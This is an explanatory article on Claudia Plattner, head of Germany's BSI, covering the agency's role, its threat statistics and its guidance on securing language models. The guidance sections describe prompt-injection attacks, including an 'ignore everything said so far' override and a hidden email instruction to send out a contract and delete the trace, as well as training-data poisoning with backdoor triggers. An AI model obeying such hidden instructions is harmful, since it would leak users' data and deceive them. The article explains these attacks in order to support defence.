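# Claudia Plattner on AI security and the BSI's role in German AI oversight

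## Claudia Plattner and the agency she leads

Claudia Plattner is the president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, based in Bonn. She took office on 1 July 2023. Her views on artificial intelligence matter because her agency defends the federal government's networks, supervises the IT security of tens of thousands of institutions and publishes technical guidance on securing AI systems. In October 2026 she called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported. Germany's main authority for the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, is the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), while the BSI has a narrower role in cybersecurity and biometrics.

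### From mathematics to the BSI

Plattner studied mathematics at TU Darmstadt and earned a master's degree in applied mathematics at Tulane University in the United States. She then worked in IT for more than 20 years, according to her official BSI biography. She was chief information officer of DB Systel, the railway company Deutsche Bahn's internal IT service provider, and then director general for information systems at the European Central Bank.

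Plattner came to the BSI from the side of the organisations that have to meet its requirements. She drew on this experience when she introduced herself to the Bundestag's digital committee in September 2023. The *Protokollauszug der 43. Sitzung* (2023) records her telling members that security audits could no longer rely on documents alone and had to examine the code itself, inside the automated pipelines that companies now use to build software.

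Her predecessor, Arne Schönbohm, led the agency from February 2016 to the end of 2022, according to the Bundesregierung's *Abberufung des Präsidenten des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik Arne Schönbohm*. On 7 October 2022 a satirical television programme accused him of contacts with an association he had once chaired. Eleven days later the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred him from his duties. She cited lasting damage to public trust in his neutrality, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Erschüttertes Vertrauen* (2022). The Record's *Germany’s new cyber chief to ‘intensify and focus’ work shaping European rules* reports that the complaints concerned links to a business with ties to Russian intelligence and were not upheld. Plattner therefore inherited an agency whose political independence was already in dispute.

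### What the BSI does

The BSI's oldest job is protecting the federal government's own systems. It runs a malware detection system on the federal networks and a National IT Situation Centre that watches for attacks. Its tasks in the legal text published by the Bundestag (2025) also include warning the public, telling affected parties about vulnerabilities, and acting as Germany's incident response team and contact point under NIS-2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. *BSIG 2025*, the legal database Lexmea's edition of the BSI Act, also includes a part on certification, declarations of conformity and security labels for products.

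The BSI's supervision of companies has grown fastest. Before the German law implementing NIS-2, the BSI Act covered about 4,500 institutions, mainly operators of critical infrastructure and providers of digital services. The new law, which the Bundestag passed in November 2025, raises the number to about 29,500, according to Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025). These institutions must register with the BSI, report significant security incidents and manage their risks with technical and organisational measures. The law also makes the BSI the federal administration's chief information security officer (CISO), responsible for coordinating security across ministries and agencies.

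The BSI had about 1,500 staff for this work in September 2023. Plattner told the digital committee that even ten times as many would have no chance of doing it alone, and that Germany needed a domestic market for security products. She also asked for 38 million euros more than the following year's draft budget provided.

The BSI's powers are limited. It does not hack back, that is, break into an attacker's computers to disable them. In 2023, Plattner confirmed that the agency relied entirely on defence. In its *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages* (2025), the BSI asked for permission to scan every address in the German internet for publicly known vulnerabilities so that it could warn the owners. At the time, it could do this mainly for federal bodies, critical infrastructure and large digital services, although attackers regularly scan everything.

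### Under the Interior Ministry

Section 1 of the current BSI Act, in Lexmea's *BSIG 2025*, places the agency within the Interior Ministry's remit and makes it the central national body for information security. Plattner described how the two divide the work when a member of the digital committee asked whether she understood the intelligence services' concerns about components from the Chinese company Huawei in Germany's 5G network. She replied that the BSI had examined the technology and supplied its expertise, and that the overall judgement lay by law with the ministry.

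The case for more independence starts from a conflict inside that ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police and domestic intelligence. Investigators can use an unrepaired software flaw to get into a suspect's phone, while the BSI's job is to get that flaw fixed for everyone. The digital-policy association D64 argued in *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, that companies and citizens must be able to trust that the BSI does not leave flaws open at the request of security agencies. D64 wanted the BSI to have the kind of independence that data protection authorities have, and it opposed a change in civil service law that would make the BSI's president easier to remove.

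Herpig (2020), in *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, considered several ways to make the BSI more independent of the ministry, including limiting the ministry to checking whether the BSI acts lawfully, moving the agency to another ministry, and making it a supreme federal authority outside all ministries. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised a more independent BSI but did not settle on any of these options.

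Plattner asked for less than D64 did. In 2023 she told the digital committee that the BSI needed a strong ministry behind it and that separating the two made no sense. She wanted people to believe that the agency presents technical facts as it sees them, even when this causes a row with the ministry. A year later, in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, Plattner (2024) openly acknowledged the conflict between public security and information security and proposed wording to soften it. Under her proposal, the law would call the BSI a "self-standing" federal authority that works with "professional independence", the ministry would report to parliament every two years on the individual instructions it gives the agency, and the BSI would no longer have to report to the Interior Ministry when it advises other ministries.

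Plattner herself has made part of the case against full separation. Her proposal would keep the BSI within the ministry's remit, which she argued would preserve a high degree of democratic legitimacy. At her inauguration she had also given a practical reason, saying that a question can look blue from the cyber side and a different colour from another side, and that the ministry has to put the whole picture together. This is a fair answer on questions such as Huawei, which also involve trade and foreign policy. It is weaker on software flaws, because people will report fewer of them to an agency they suspect of withholding them.

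The law has changed only a little. The old section 1, in Lexmea's *BSIG (not in force)*, required the BSI to work on a scientific and technical basis in its tasks for the federal ministries. The current section extends this to all its tasks but does not contain the terms "self-standing" or "professional independence". In October 2025 the BSI was still asking for a legal guarantee that its supervisors could not give it instructions when it passes security flaws on to manufacturers. It explained that people who find flaws often worry that it might withhold them. The Interior Ministry's 2026 draft of a further cybersecurity law would widen the BSI's powers to hunt for intruders in other organisations' systems. In *Stellungnahme von Dr. Sven Herpig*, Herpig objected that the planned staff would be enough for only three such operations a year, and that Germany still had no transparent procedure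 for deciding whether the state discloses or withholds a flaw.

### Europe and digital sovereignty

Plattner's approach to AI follows from her broader view of technology made outside Germany. The first part of that view is that cybersecurity requires work at the European level. "There is no point in trying to do cyber within one nation," she said at her inauguration in 2023, comparing the attempt to telling water to stay on one side of a lake. She saw EU legislation as the most effective tool.

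The second part is a judgement about what Europe can build. In September 2023 she told the digital committee, with regret, that Europe lacked the capability of some US companies. She thought Germany could hardly produce a new office suite or cloud overnight, but could build its own protections, such as control over encryption keys and the hardware that stores them, and then use American services with those protections in place.

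This view drew little attention until 12 August 2025, when the news agency dpa reported her as saying that digital sovereignty was out of reach for Germany for the time being. Digital sovereignty here means the ability to choose, run and control one's own technology. The Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source software companies, responded with an open letter. According to DAASI International's *Open letter to Claudia Plattner (BSI)* (2025), 59 other supporters joined it. The letter, *Digitale Souveränität für Deutschland und Europa ist möglich!* (2025), accepted that Germany depends on US suppliers in central fields. But it objected to her remark that American companies were "ten years ahead" in investment, describing this as a marketing narrative that officials use to put off buying European products. It said that working alternatives existed in cloud computing, office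 collaboration, AI and other areas, and that many dependencies could shrink quickly if public bodies considered these products in their tenders.

Plattner denied having called European sovereignty unattainable. "I firmly reject such reports, I never said that," she told dpa, as translated in heise online's *Digital dependency*. heise online's *Open source providers* summarises her fuller answer, which sorted technology into three groups by what the state should do about it. The first is products that people just want to buy and use. In the second, Germany and Europe should aim for world-class products of their own, and she wanted most of the money to go there. For the rest, non-European products can stay in use for now behind a "control layer", a technical barrier that leaves the customer in charge of data and administration. She pointed out that the letter's list omitted mobile operating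 systems, network technology and components for the energy sector, and she invited the signatories to talks.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The signatories were talking about what a public authority could buy right away, while Plattner was talking about all the technology a country depends on. Achim Weiß, who heads the German cloud company Ionos and would gain from a turn away from US suppliers, conceded to heise online that European products could not replace everything. He also said there were enough solutions for the normal workloads of small and medium-sized German companies, which supports the signatories on procurement.

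A harder objection is that the BSI's own projects with Google, Amazon and Microsoft might tie Germany more closely to these companies. Plattner replied that the work gives her staff the deep understanding of the big cloud services that they need to plan a move away from them. That is plausible, but it depends on somebody carrying out the move. And while a control layer may stop a foreign government from reading the data, that government could still order a company to switch the service off.

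In December 2025 Plattner applied the argument to AI in *Achieving digital sovereignty faster* (Plattner and Seiller, 2025), written with Florian Seiller, who works on strategy at the BSI. They called for a "dual strategy" of strengthening European suppliers and adapting or embedding non-European products so that Germany can use them safely. In AI, they argued, the dependence has several layers. A few American and Chinese companies train and host the most powerful models, and usually license them restrictively or offer them only through their own clouds. The specialized chips come from a handful of firms in a few regions, and users often cannot verify the training data. Plattner and Seiller disagree with the open letter because they consider alternatives to foreign AI suppliers limited at present and a sudden full switch impossible.

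By July 2026 she was backing a much more ambitious project, a second European "frontier" language model, meaning one that can compete with the best in the world. She proposed it in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* with Fritzi Köhler-Geib, who sits on the board of the Bundesbank, and Kristina Sinemus, digital minister of the state of Hesse (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026). One of their two routes to such a model is an "AI Airbus", named after the aircraft maker that European countries built up from 1970. Two to four countries would each contribute an experienced company and start-up capital, the EU would pay the new firm to develop the model, and public buyers would give it special treatment. Their plans for cloud services keep the dual strategy, with one EU-wide framework contract with European providers and another with American ones. They also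 want a much simpler and leaner AI Act.

### AI and legal terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or actions in response to input. It becomes an agent when its operator lets it carry out steps by itself, such as running programs or sending messages. Prompt injection exploits the fact that an LLM receives instructions and ordinary material in the same form. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole mailbox, and the assistant may follow it. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered recording that passes for a real one. Plattner and Seiller want senders to sign authentic material digitally, so that a video of the chancellor would carry the chancellery's signature.

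The AI Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses, including those on cybersecurity, apply to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use or type of product. A market surveillance authority checks products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. A notifying authority authorises the organisations that assess products before sale. The KI-MIG, a German law of July 2026, divides these jobs among the authorities. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur form the core of the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), which has no regulatory powers.

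Two other European laws overlap with the AI Act. NIS-2 puts duties on organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to software. The BSI's figures on attacks come mostly from its annual situation report (Lagebericht) on IT security in Germany.

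## What Plattner says about AI-enabled attacks, and what the BSI's figures show

Plattner's earliest warnings about AI mostly concerned forged text, voices and pictures. By 2026 she was talking about systems that look for software weaknesses and attack them with little human help. When she presented her first situation report in November 2023, she called the situation "worrying", according to *BSI sees major threat from cybercrime*. She also asked for faster action on the risks of AI. In its announcement, reprinted by B2B Cyber Security, the BSI warned that tools for making and altering text, voices and images were becoming easier to get and use, which raised the risk of disinformation and cyberbullying.

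Three months later, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, her main concern was speed. BSI's *Claudia Plattner discussed with security experts the risks associated with hybrid threats* (2024) records three points she made on a panel called "HackGPT?". Attackers with AI could exploit a new vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets them in, within days or even hours, so defences had to work at least as fast. Language models could leak sensitive information through prompt injection, so organisations should store only what is necessary in them. Defenders also needed enough people who understand AI.

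Her tone was calmer in a 2024 interview with the IT company Bechtle, where she said that with a strong response "we can keep it a level playing field". She and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, took a similar view when they presented that year's situation report on 12 November. According to MyBusinessFuture's *BSI Report* (2026), they judged the situation tense but said the state and companies were becoming more resilient. A year later, osna.fm's *Germany's Cybersecurity Remains Vulnerable, BSI Warns* quoted her as saying "any institution or individual accessible via the internet is potentially at risk".

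Plattner's warnings became stronger in 2026. In August she told Deutschlandfunk that Germany was permanently under fire (*BSI-Präsidentin Plattner fordert mehr Schutz vor Cyberangriffen*, 2026). In October, when she criticised the AI companies' handling of security, Stuttgarter Zeitung quoted her as saying that turbulent times lay ahead. Presenting the new situation report on 19 November, she said that the disruption from high-performance agentic AI had "set new standards" (Knauth, *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, 2026).

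### How AI helps an attacker

The simplest way AI helps attackers is with language. Clumsy German used to make many phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening a harmful file, easy to spot. *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), a blog post by the German email provider mailbox, points out that attackers who speak no German can now send faultless messages written for one particular recipient. With a few seconds of recorded speech, attackers can also imitate a managing director on the phone and ask for an urgent transfer.

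AI can also write malicious code, which lets less skilled people attempt attacks that once took an experienced team. The larger change is that an AI agent can find a vulnerability and build an exploit, the code that makes use of it, in one go. Attackers used to need different expertise for each step. An agent can also combine several individually minor weaknesses into a route through a network.

After the break-in, an agent can continue the attack by exploring the network and spreading through it. It works around the clock on many targets at once, and people need to step in at only a few points. The number of available experts used to limit how many such attacks could happen at the same time, and AI removes much of that limit.

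### The 2024 assessment and the models of 2026

In April 2024 the BSI published an assessment of how AI affects cyber threats. The BSI found that language models were already improving phishing and helping people write simple malicious code. It judged that agents able to break into any chosen network by themselves did not exist and were unlikely to appear in the near future. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in language models soon.

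That assumption did not hold for long. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because it was too dangerous for the public. Swiss IT Magazine's *Claude Mythos mit Maulkorb* reports that a restricted version with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, followed in June. In April, a preview version of Mythos had become the first model to take over a small, weakly defended practice network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

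This result is evidence against the forecast the BSI made only two years earlier, in April 2024. It does not prove that such a model can break into any company an attacker chooses, because the practice network was small and weakly defended.

The BSI has since changed its view. Its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) describes agentic AI as a tool that attackers now use to find vulnerabilities, develop exploits and spread after breaking in. The agency raised its rating of the situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing AI and the rise in attacks on vulnerabilities.

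### What the situation reports measure

Each BSI situation report covers the twelve months to the end of June. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) lists the five things the agency observes: threats, attack surface, hazards, damage and resilience. Malware, for example, is a threat, and a web server is part of the attack surface. When a threat meets the attack surface, the result is a hazard, such as an attack, and resilience determines how much damage follows.

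The figures most often quoted from the last three reports are these:

| | July 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware variants | 309,000 a day | 280,000 a day | variants sent by email down 20% |
| New vulnerabilities | 78 a day | 119 a day | 160 a day |
| Attacks that exploit vulnerabilities | – | up 38% | up 48% |
| Average time from disclosure to first exploitation | – | 53 days | 25 days |

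The malware figures show almost nothing about attackers' use of AI. Criminals have long used simple programs to make small changes to existing malware so that virus scanners do not recognise it, and each change can count as a new variant. The count also fell between the 2024 and 2025 reports, while language models improved quickly. mgm's *BSI IT Status Report 2025*, which gives the figure of 280,000, also lists 950 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. That figure counts reports from victims and does not measure AI use either.

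The number of new vulnerabilities is a little more informative, since AI makes flaws easier to find. But it has risen for other reasons too, such as the growing amount of software, and it includes flaws found by people who want to fix them. The first two numbers in that row are also hard to compare. The BSI reported a 24% increase for the year to June 2025, which implies about 96 vulnerabilities a day the year before, but it had published a figure of 78. It must have changed either its data or its way of counting.

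The time to exploitation is the best evidence for Plattner's argument. Grams IT's *BSI-Lagebericht 2026* (2026), an IT blogger's close reading of the report, shows that the quarterly average fell from 61 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 8 days in the second quarter of 2026. The average was still much longer when Plattner spoke of "days or even hours" in Munich, but two years later her remark was a fair description. After someone published a demonstration of a flaw called React2Shell on 4 December 2025, waves of attacks began within hours.

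The eight-day figure can only cover vulnerabilities that somebody has exploited, so it does not mean that attackers use all 160 of each day's new flaws within eight days. If the BSI sorts flaws by the date they became public, exploitation in the latest quarter will also look faster than it was, because flaws that take longer to exploit are not yet in the data. But the fall over two years is too large and steady for this effect to explain.

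In 2026 the BSI combined its measurements into a single number, the BSI Cyber Index, with 2024 set at 100. The index averaged 170 points over the reporting period, 50% more than a year earlier. It stayed around 130 until the end of 2025, then rose to 181 in the first quarter of 2026 and 238 in the second.

Most of that rise did not come from more attacks. The vulnerable attack surface score rose by 117%, the damage score by 33% and the attack score by only 9%. Attacks that exploit vulnerabilities rose by 48%, and according to mailbox they account for nearly all of the growth in attacks. Some news reports, including Knauth's, gave 48% as the increase in all attacks, about five times the actual increase.

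Grams IT also criticises the index for leaving out resilience. An organisation that gets better at detecting intruders or restoring its data does lower the index only indirectly, if the damage falls. But Grams IT goes too far in saying that the index can really only rise or stand still, since fewer exposed systems or fewer attacks would bring it down.

Several of the report's most striking numbers have little to do with AI. The BSI notified internet providers of about 75,400 infected systems a day, 89% more than a year earlier. Of these, 88% were Android devices, mostly household electronics such as cheap television boxes, and some left the factory with the malware already installed. The BSI also attributes part of the index's rise to higher ransom payments per case.

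The remaining figures, for exploitation attacks, scans for vulnerable systems (up 57%) and the shrinking time to exploitation, all fit the BSI's account of AI, but none shows that AI is the cause. The jump in the index in early 2026 coincides with a jump in what the models could do. But the BSI counts scans and exploitation attacks on honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers, and a honeypot usually records what arrived without showing whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent sent it. The time to exploitation had also been falling since 2024, before the strongest models existed. The BSI's explanation is probably mostly right, but it is an inference from these trends and what the models can demonstrably do.

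The clearest case came after the reporting period, in autumn 2026, when people using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. mailbox reports that technical details leaked before the official update on 21 October and that thousands of attempted attacks followed within the first hours. Companies, hospitals and universities took web servers offline as a precaution. In *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), the industry association Bitkom also reported that AI plays a growing role in attacks on German companies. It put the damage from data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage at more than 211 billion euros, about three quarters of it from cyberattacks.

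### The dispute over the 2025 statistics

In its handout for the 2025 report, the BSI quotes Plattner as saying that the security situation had become more measurable and that the report gave priority to statistical indicators for the first time. The parliamentary group of the AfD, the largest opposition party, disagreed. In a formal question to the government, it noted that the report had more than 70 charts and tables, over twice as many as before. It argued that these only gave the appearance of empirical evidence, because descriptive statistics are open to interpretation and many attacks go unreported.

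The government's answer, *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025), does not address this charge directly. The government conceded that its data on the number of attack campaigns by state-linked hackers were not solid enough to publish, and that it did not know which industries the affected small and medium-sized companies belonged to. When the members asked for a number to support the claim that new vulnerabilities hit such companies "particularly often", the government gave none, answering instead that successful attacks on large companies were falling and incidents at smaller ones were rising.

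The BSI had better support for the claim that companies misjudge their own security. In one survey, about 90% of small and medium-sized companies rated their cybersecurity as rather good or very good. Companies that took a basic security check met only 56% of its minimum requirements on average. The two figures come from different groups of companies, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

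The AfD's objection is strong for figures that depend on victims reporting attacks, such as the 950 ransomware cases. It is much weaker for scans, honeypot attacks and published vulnerabilities, which the BSI can count without such reports. Those numbers are evidence of a trend, but they don't show its cause, and the same problem arose again a year later with AI.

### Deepfakes, disinformation and elections

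The experts on the Munich panel in 2024, a year with many elections, expected attacks on critical infrastructure and widespread disinformation. They thought the aim would be to cause chaos and weaken trust in governments. Disinformation was also one of the main dangers in the 2024 situation report, and Security.Table's *BSI Report 2025* (2025) lists the use of AI for manipulation among the following year's warnings.

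In a prominent German example from November 2023, the activist art group Zentrum für Politische Schönheit published a fake video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to announce an attempt to ban the AfD. The group meant it as a political intervention, and many viewers could work out that it was fake. A hostile government could use the same method shortly before an election and leave no obvious clues that the video was fake. Plattner and Seiller proposed that the chancellery digitally sign its videos to address this kind of case.

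The BSI's advice to the public has relied partly on visible and audible mistakes, such as blurred edges around a face, stiff expressions or a metallic voice. This advice becomes less useful as each new generation of software makes fewer of these mistakes. A signature, or a call back to a known number, works however good the fake is. But signatures help only if people look for them, and an unsigned video may be genuine.

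None of the BSI's headline figures counts deepfakes or measures their effect on voters, so Plattner's warnings on elections have much less data behind them than her warnings on vulnerabilities. osna.fm's *Authorities Call for Urgent Public Safety and Education* reports a survey by the BSI and the police that points to more ordinary problems. One in ten people in Germany experienced cybercrime in the past year, most often online shopping fraud. Only 46% use secure passwords, and 40% use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Plattner responded by asking for simpler advice and for schools to teach the subject.

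### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Plattner treats AI as both a threat and a defensive tool. When Bechtle asked how the BSI uses it in a serious incident, she said that AI can search a huge amount of data and pick out a few anomalies, which a person then examines before making a decision. In the same interview, she said, for example, that AI can write better malware but also more secure code, and that it can hide an intruder in a network or help to find one faster. In 2024, the BSI was also researching AI-based systems for detecting attacks.

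Criminals and manufacturers can use the same AI model to find security flaws, but manufacturers see the source code first and can repair flaws before the product is on sale. An expert quoted in LKZ's *Experte* (2026) expects AI to help defenders in this way eventually, though vulnerabilities will remain a problem for some time because attackers can now exploit new ones within minutes or hours.

The symmetry ends once a flaw is public, because a repair helps only those who install it. Many organisations install updates once a month, so a new update waits about 15 days on average, almost twice the 8 days that attackers needed in mid-2026. Many others are far slower. In late October 2025, 92% of the roughly 33,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers openly reachable in Germany were running outdated versions, which attackers can break into without any advance in AI.

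Plattner's "level playing field" always depended on a strong and agile response, which by her own account Germany has not produced. *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 she still described companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure as inadequately protected. She appears to think attackers are ahead for now, mainly because defenders are slow to use what they already have.

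The BSI advises organisations to install updates for serious flaws immediately on any system reachable from the internet, and to search the system for intruders if the update came late. This may soon not be enough, because the agency expects most vulnerabilities exploited in the next reporting period to be zero-days, flaws that attackers use before an update exists. An organisation has to detect intruders who use zero-days quickly and limit the damage to a small part of its network.

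## The BSI's technical guidance on securing and testing AI models

The BSI advises organisations that run AI systems to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit what an intruder can reach. It gives them similar advice about their networks. Specialists at the agency write this guidance, so it is separate evidence from Plattner's own statements.

### Who writes the guidance

In 2019 the BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work on test criteria, methods and tools. According to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency needed new criteria, methods and tools because standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to AI systems.

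Much of the work happens in Saarbrücken, where the BSI has had an office on the university campus since 2021. According to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a talk by one of the agency's AI specialists (Kühn, 2025), the office has about 30 staff and two AI units. One unit works on security in AI, and the other develops methods for assessing AI systems and gives technical support to digital consumer protection. The office's staff is equal to about 2% of the BSI's 2023 workforce, although other BSI teams also work on AI.

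In their guidance, the BSI's specialists tell organisations to assume that users might see anything a model can access. This is a good reason to follow the advice Plattner gave in Munich to store only what is necessary.

### The guide to generative AI

The BSI's broadest guide is *Generative AI Models* (2024) by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues. Plattner is not one of its eighteen named authors. The guide is for companies and authorities considering models that generate text, images or video. The latest version, 2.0 of January 2025, sorts 28 risks into three groups.

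Nine of the risks arise when people use a model with no harmful intent. Users depend on the company that runs the model and often cannot find out how the company trained or secured it. The company may receive whatever they type in, as well as their emails if the model manages them. Models also invent facts and sources and write code with security holes. Because the text reads so well, people tend to trust it too much, which is called automation bias.

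Seven risks come from people who use a working model for harmful ends, such as forging evidence, imitating a manager's writing style or identifying people in anonymised court rulings. In one of the less obvious methods, an attacker asks a model for software packages that solve a common programming problem, sees it recommend one that does not exist, and publishes a malicious package under that name. A programmer who later gets the same recommendation may install it.

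In January 2025, Alt and colleagues saw no evidence that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware, and they thought AI could hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. These views no longer fit the BSI's own 2026 assessment of agentic AI.

The remaining twelve risks are attacks on the model itself. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data, the finished model or the documents it retrieves. This can plant a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a certain word appears in the input. Privacy attacks extract information, sometimes including passages that appeared only once or a few times in the training data. Evasion attacks, such as prompt injection, manipulate the input while the model is running.

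The first version, the BSI's *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), covered only text models but already warned of instructions hidden in websites and documents. In April 2024 the BSI gathered the countermeasures into one chapter and added a table showing which measure helps against which risk. Version 2.0 added image and video generators and two more ways of poisoning a model. The number of risks stayed at 28 because the BSI merged several older entries. The BSI plans to cover further areas, such as audio generators.

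Alt and colleagues recommend 20 measures and assign each to developers, operators or users. Developers should record where their training data came from and use cryptographically signed data where possible. They can also collect web pages at irregular intervals, so an attacker has to keep a page altered for a long time to get it into the training data. Organisations should set criteria for choosing a model, such as how its maker tested it and what risks remain. They should restrict who may use it, train their staff and check outputs that could have serious consequences.

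Some measures create risks of their own. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, reduces invented facts but gives attackers a collection of documents to tamper with. Other measures do not work well yet. Programs that detect AI-written text often fail on short or slightly edited passages, so the guide recommends treating their results only as an indication.

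The BSI followed its own advice when it used a language model to help translate the guide into English. It was going to publish the text anyway, so confidentiality was not a concern, and staff proofread the translation for invented content.

The guide is most useful to organisations for protecting and testing their own AI systems. It is less useful to victims of misuse, because it is mostly up to the companies that build and run the models to take measures against forged content, imitation and malware.

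### Attacks through the input

In July 2023, the BSI issued a separate warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which called hidden instructions an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. The weakness comes from how the models work, so an ordinary software update cannot simply fix it.

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. Alt and colleagues describe a chatbot whose maker instructed it to produce only harmless and correct text. The software places this rule before everything the user writes. The model refuses when the user asks for an article about scientific studies showing that cats are dogs. But if the user adds that it should ignore everything said so far, the model writes the article, because the rule and the request reach it as one piece of text.

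In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. The attacker puts the instruction into a website, email or document that the model will read later. In another example from the guide, the attacker hides an instruction in white text on a white web page. An AI that summarises the page and follows the instruction will prompt the reader to enter an email address there, and the attacker collects the addresses for phishing.

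In November 2025 the BSI published a paper to help developers and IT managers who run a ready-trained model, such as OpenAI's GPT, deal with evasion attacks (Paganini, 2025, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). Hussain describes the paper in more detail in *BSI*, a blog post for the IT company ayedo. Some attackers use ordinary language, giving the model a role to play or misleading it over several messages. Others use text that looks like nonsense to a person, such as encoded instructions or a calculated string of characters at the end of a request. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences can easily miss these strings. Attackers also hide instructions in metadata, log files and compressed archives.

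The BSI suggests that developers start with three basic measures. They should allow the model only the actions it needs. They should label the data it handles and make the reasons for its actions visible. They should also use structured prompts, which mark where the instructions end and other people's text begins. Only structured prompts make the model less likely to obey an attacker. The other two measures limit the damage or help people notice it.

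More ambitious designs include the "dual LLM" pattern, in which a model that cannot act reads the untrusted text and a second model acts without reading it. Another is "plan-then-execute", in which the system breaks a task into steps that people or software can check. If the system fixes those steps before it reads anything from outside, a hidden instruction cannot easily add a new one.

According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI compiled these measures from public sources and checked that they already exist in available tools or software libraries. Their availability makes the advice practical but does not show how well each measure works. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the BSI's warning that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against such attacks. Alt and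 colleagues list 12 of their 20 measures as defenses against indirect prompt injection, but still conclude that nothing prevents input manipulation completely.

### Zero trust

If nobody can make a model immune, the system around it has to limit the harm. The BSI's general approach to this is zero trust. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* traces that approach to the assumption that an attacker has already broken in. Every person, device and program therefore gets only the rights it needs.

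In 2025 the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, applied zero trust to language models in a joint paper. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* sets out six principles, according to the catalogue entry at Uniandes, a Colombian university. Users and programs must prove who they are and what they may do. The system restricts the model's inputs and outputs. It runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which an attack cannot easily spread. Operators monitor and control the system, follow current threats, and make users aware of the risks.

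ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) adds that people should supervise critical decisions. Kühn calls blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

This advice conflicts with one of the main reasons for using AI agents, which is to get work done without supervision. An employee who has to approve every step of a long task saves little time, and one who approves hundreds of steps a day will probably stop reading them. Asking for approval only on critical decisions reduces the burden, but somebody has to work out in advance which decisions are critical.

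### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose an employee's AI assistant can read the whole mailbox, send messages and delete them. An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine question about an invoice. Below the question, the attacker has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest contract with a certain customer, send it to an outside address and delete the sent copy. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's emails, the software passes the request and the emails to the model together, and the model may carry out the hidden instruction as if the employee had written it.

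Alt and colleagues consider such attacks especially serious when a model reads text from insecure sources, has access to sensitive information and can send it out. The assistant meets all three conditions.

The developers could start by separating data from instructions. The software puts random characters before and after each email and tells the model to treat everything between them as text to summarise. Since the attacker cannot guess the characters, a fake "end of email" marker will not work. This prevents many simple attacks, but the model can still follow an instruction between the markers, because it is only trained to treat that text as data and nothing enforces the separation.

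Limited permissions help even if the attacker fools the model completely. An assistant that can open only today's emails cannot fetch an old contract. One that can write drafts but not send or delete anything cannot email the contract to the attacker or hide what it did. Information can still get out in other ways. For example, the model's summary might include a link to an image on the attacker's server, with stolen text inside the link, and the email program would send that text to the server when it loaded the image. The software therefore has to block outside images too.

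Human approval matters if the assistant needs to send messages to be useful. Before each message goes out, the employee sees the recipient, the attachment and the passage that triggered the action, and has to press a button to send it. An unknown address next to a confidential contract should make most people stop. The check fails if the employee clicks out of habit, or if the attacker has registered an address that looks almost like the customer's.

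Even with all these defences, the attacker can influence what the employee reads. A hidden instruction might lead the model to include a false bank account change for a supplier in its summary. The assistant needs no special permission for this, and no approval button appears, because the employee makes the payment. The employee can guard against this by reading the original email and calling the supplier on a known number.

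### How the BSI tests AI systems

The BSI also draws up criteria that auditors can use to examine AI systems. Its first catalogue, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) of 2021, covers AI services that customers use over the internet. The criteria address subjects such as the quality of the training data and whether the provider can trace which data went into each version of a model.

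The BSI describes AIC4 as a starting point for professional users to assess a service for their own purposes. A pass therefore does not prove that the service is safe for a particular customer, who may connect it to confidential files or let it act without supervision. The catalogue was written before chatbots began to spread in late 2022, although the BSI revises the criteria regularly.

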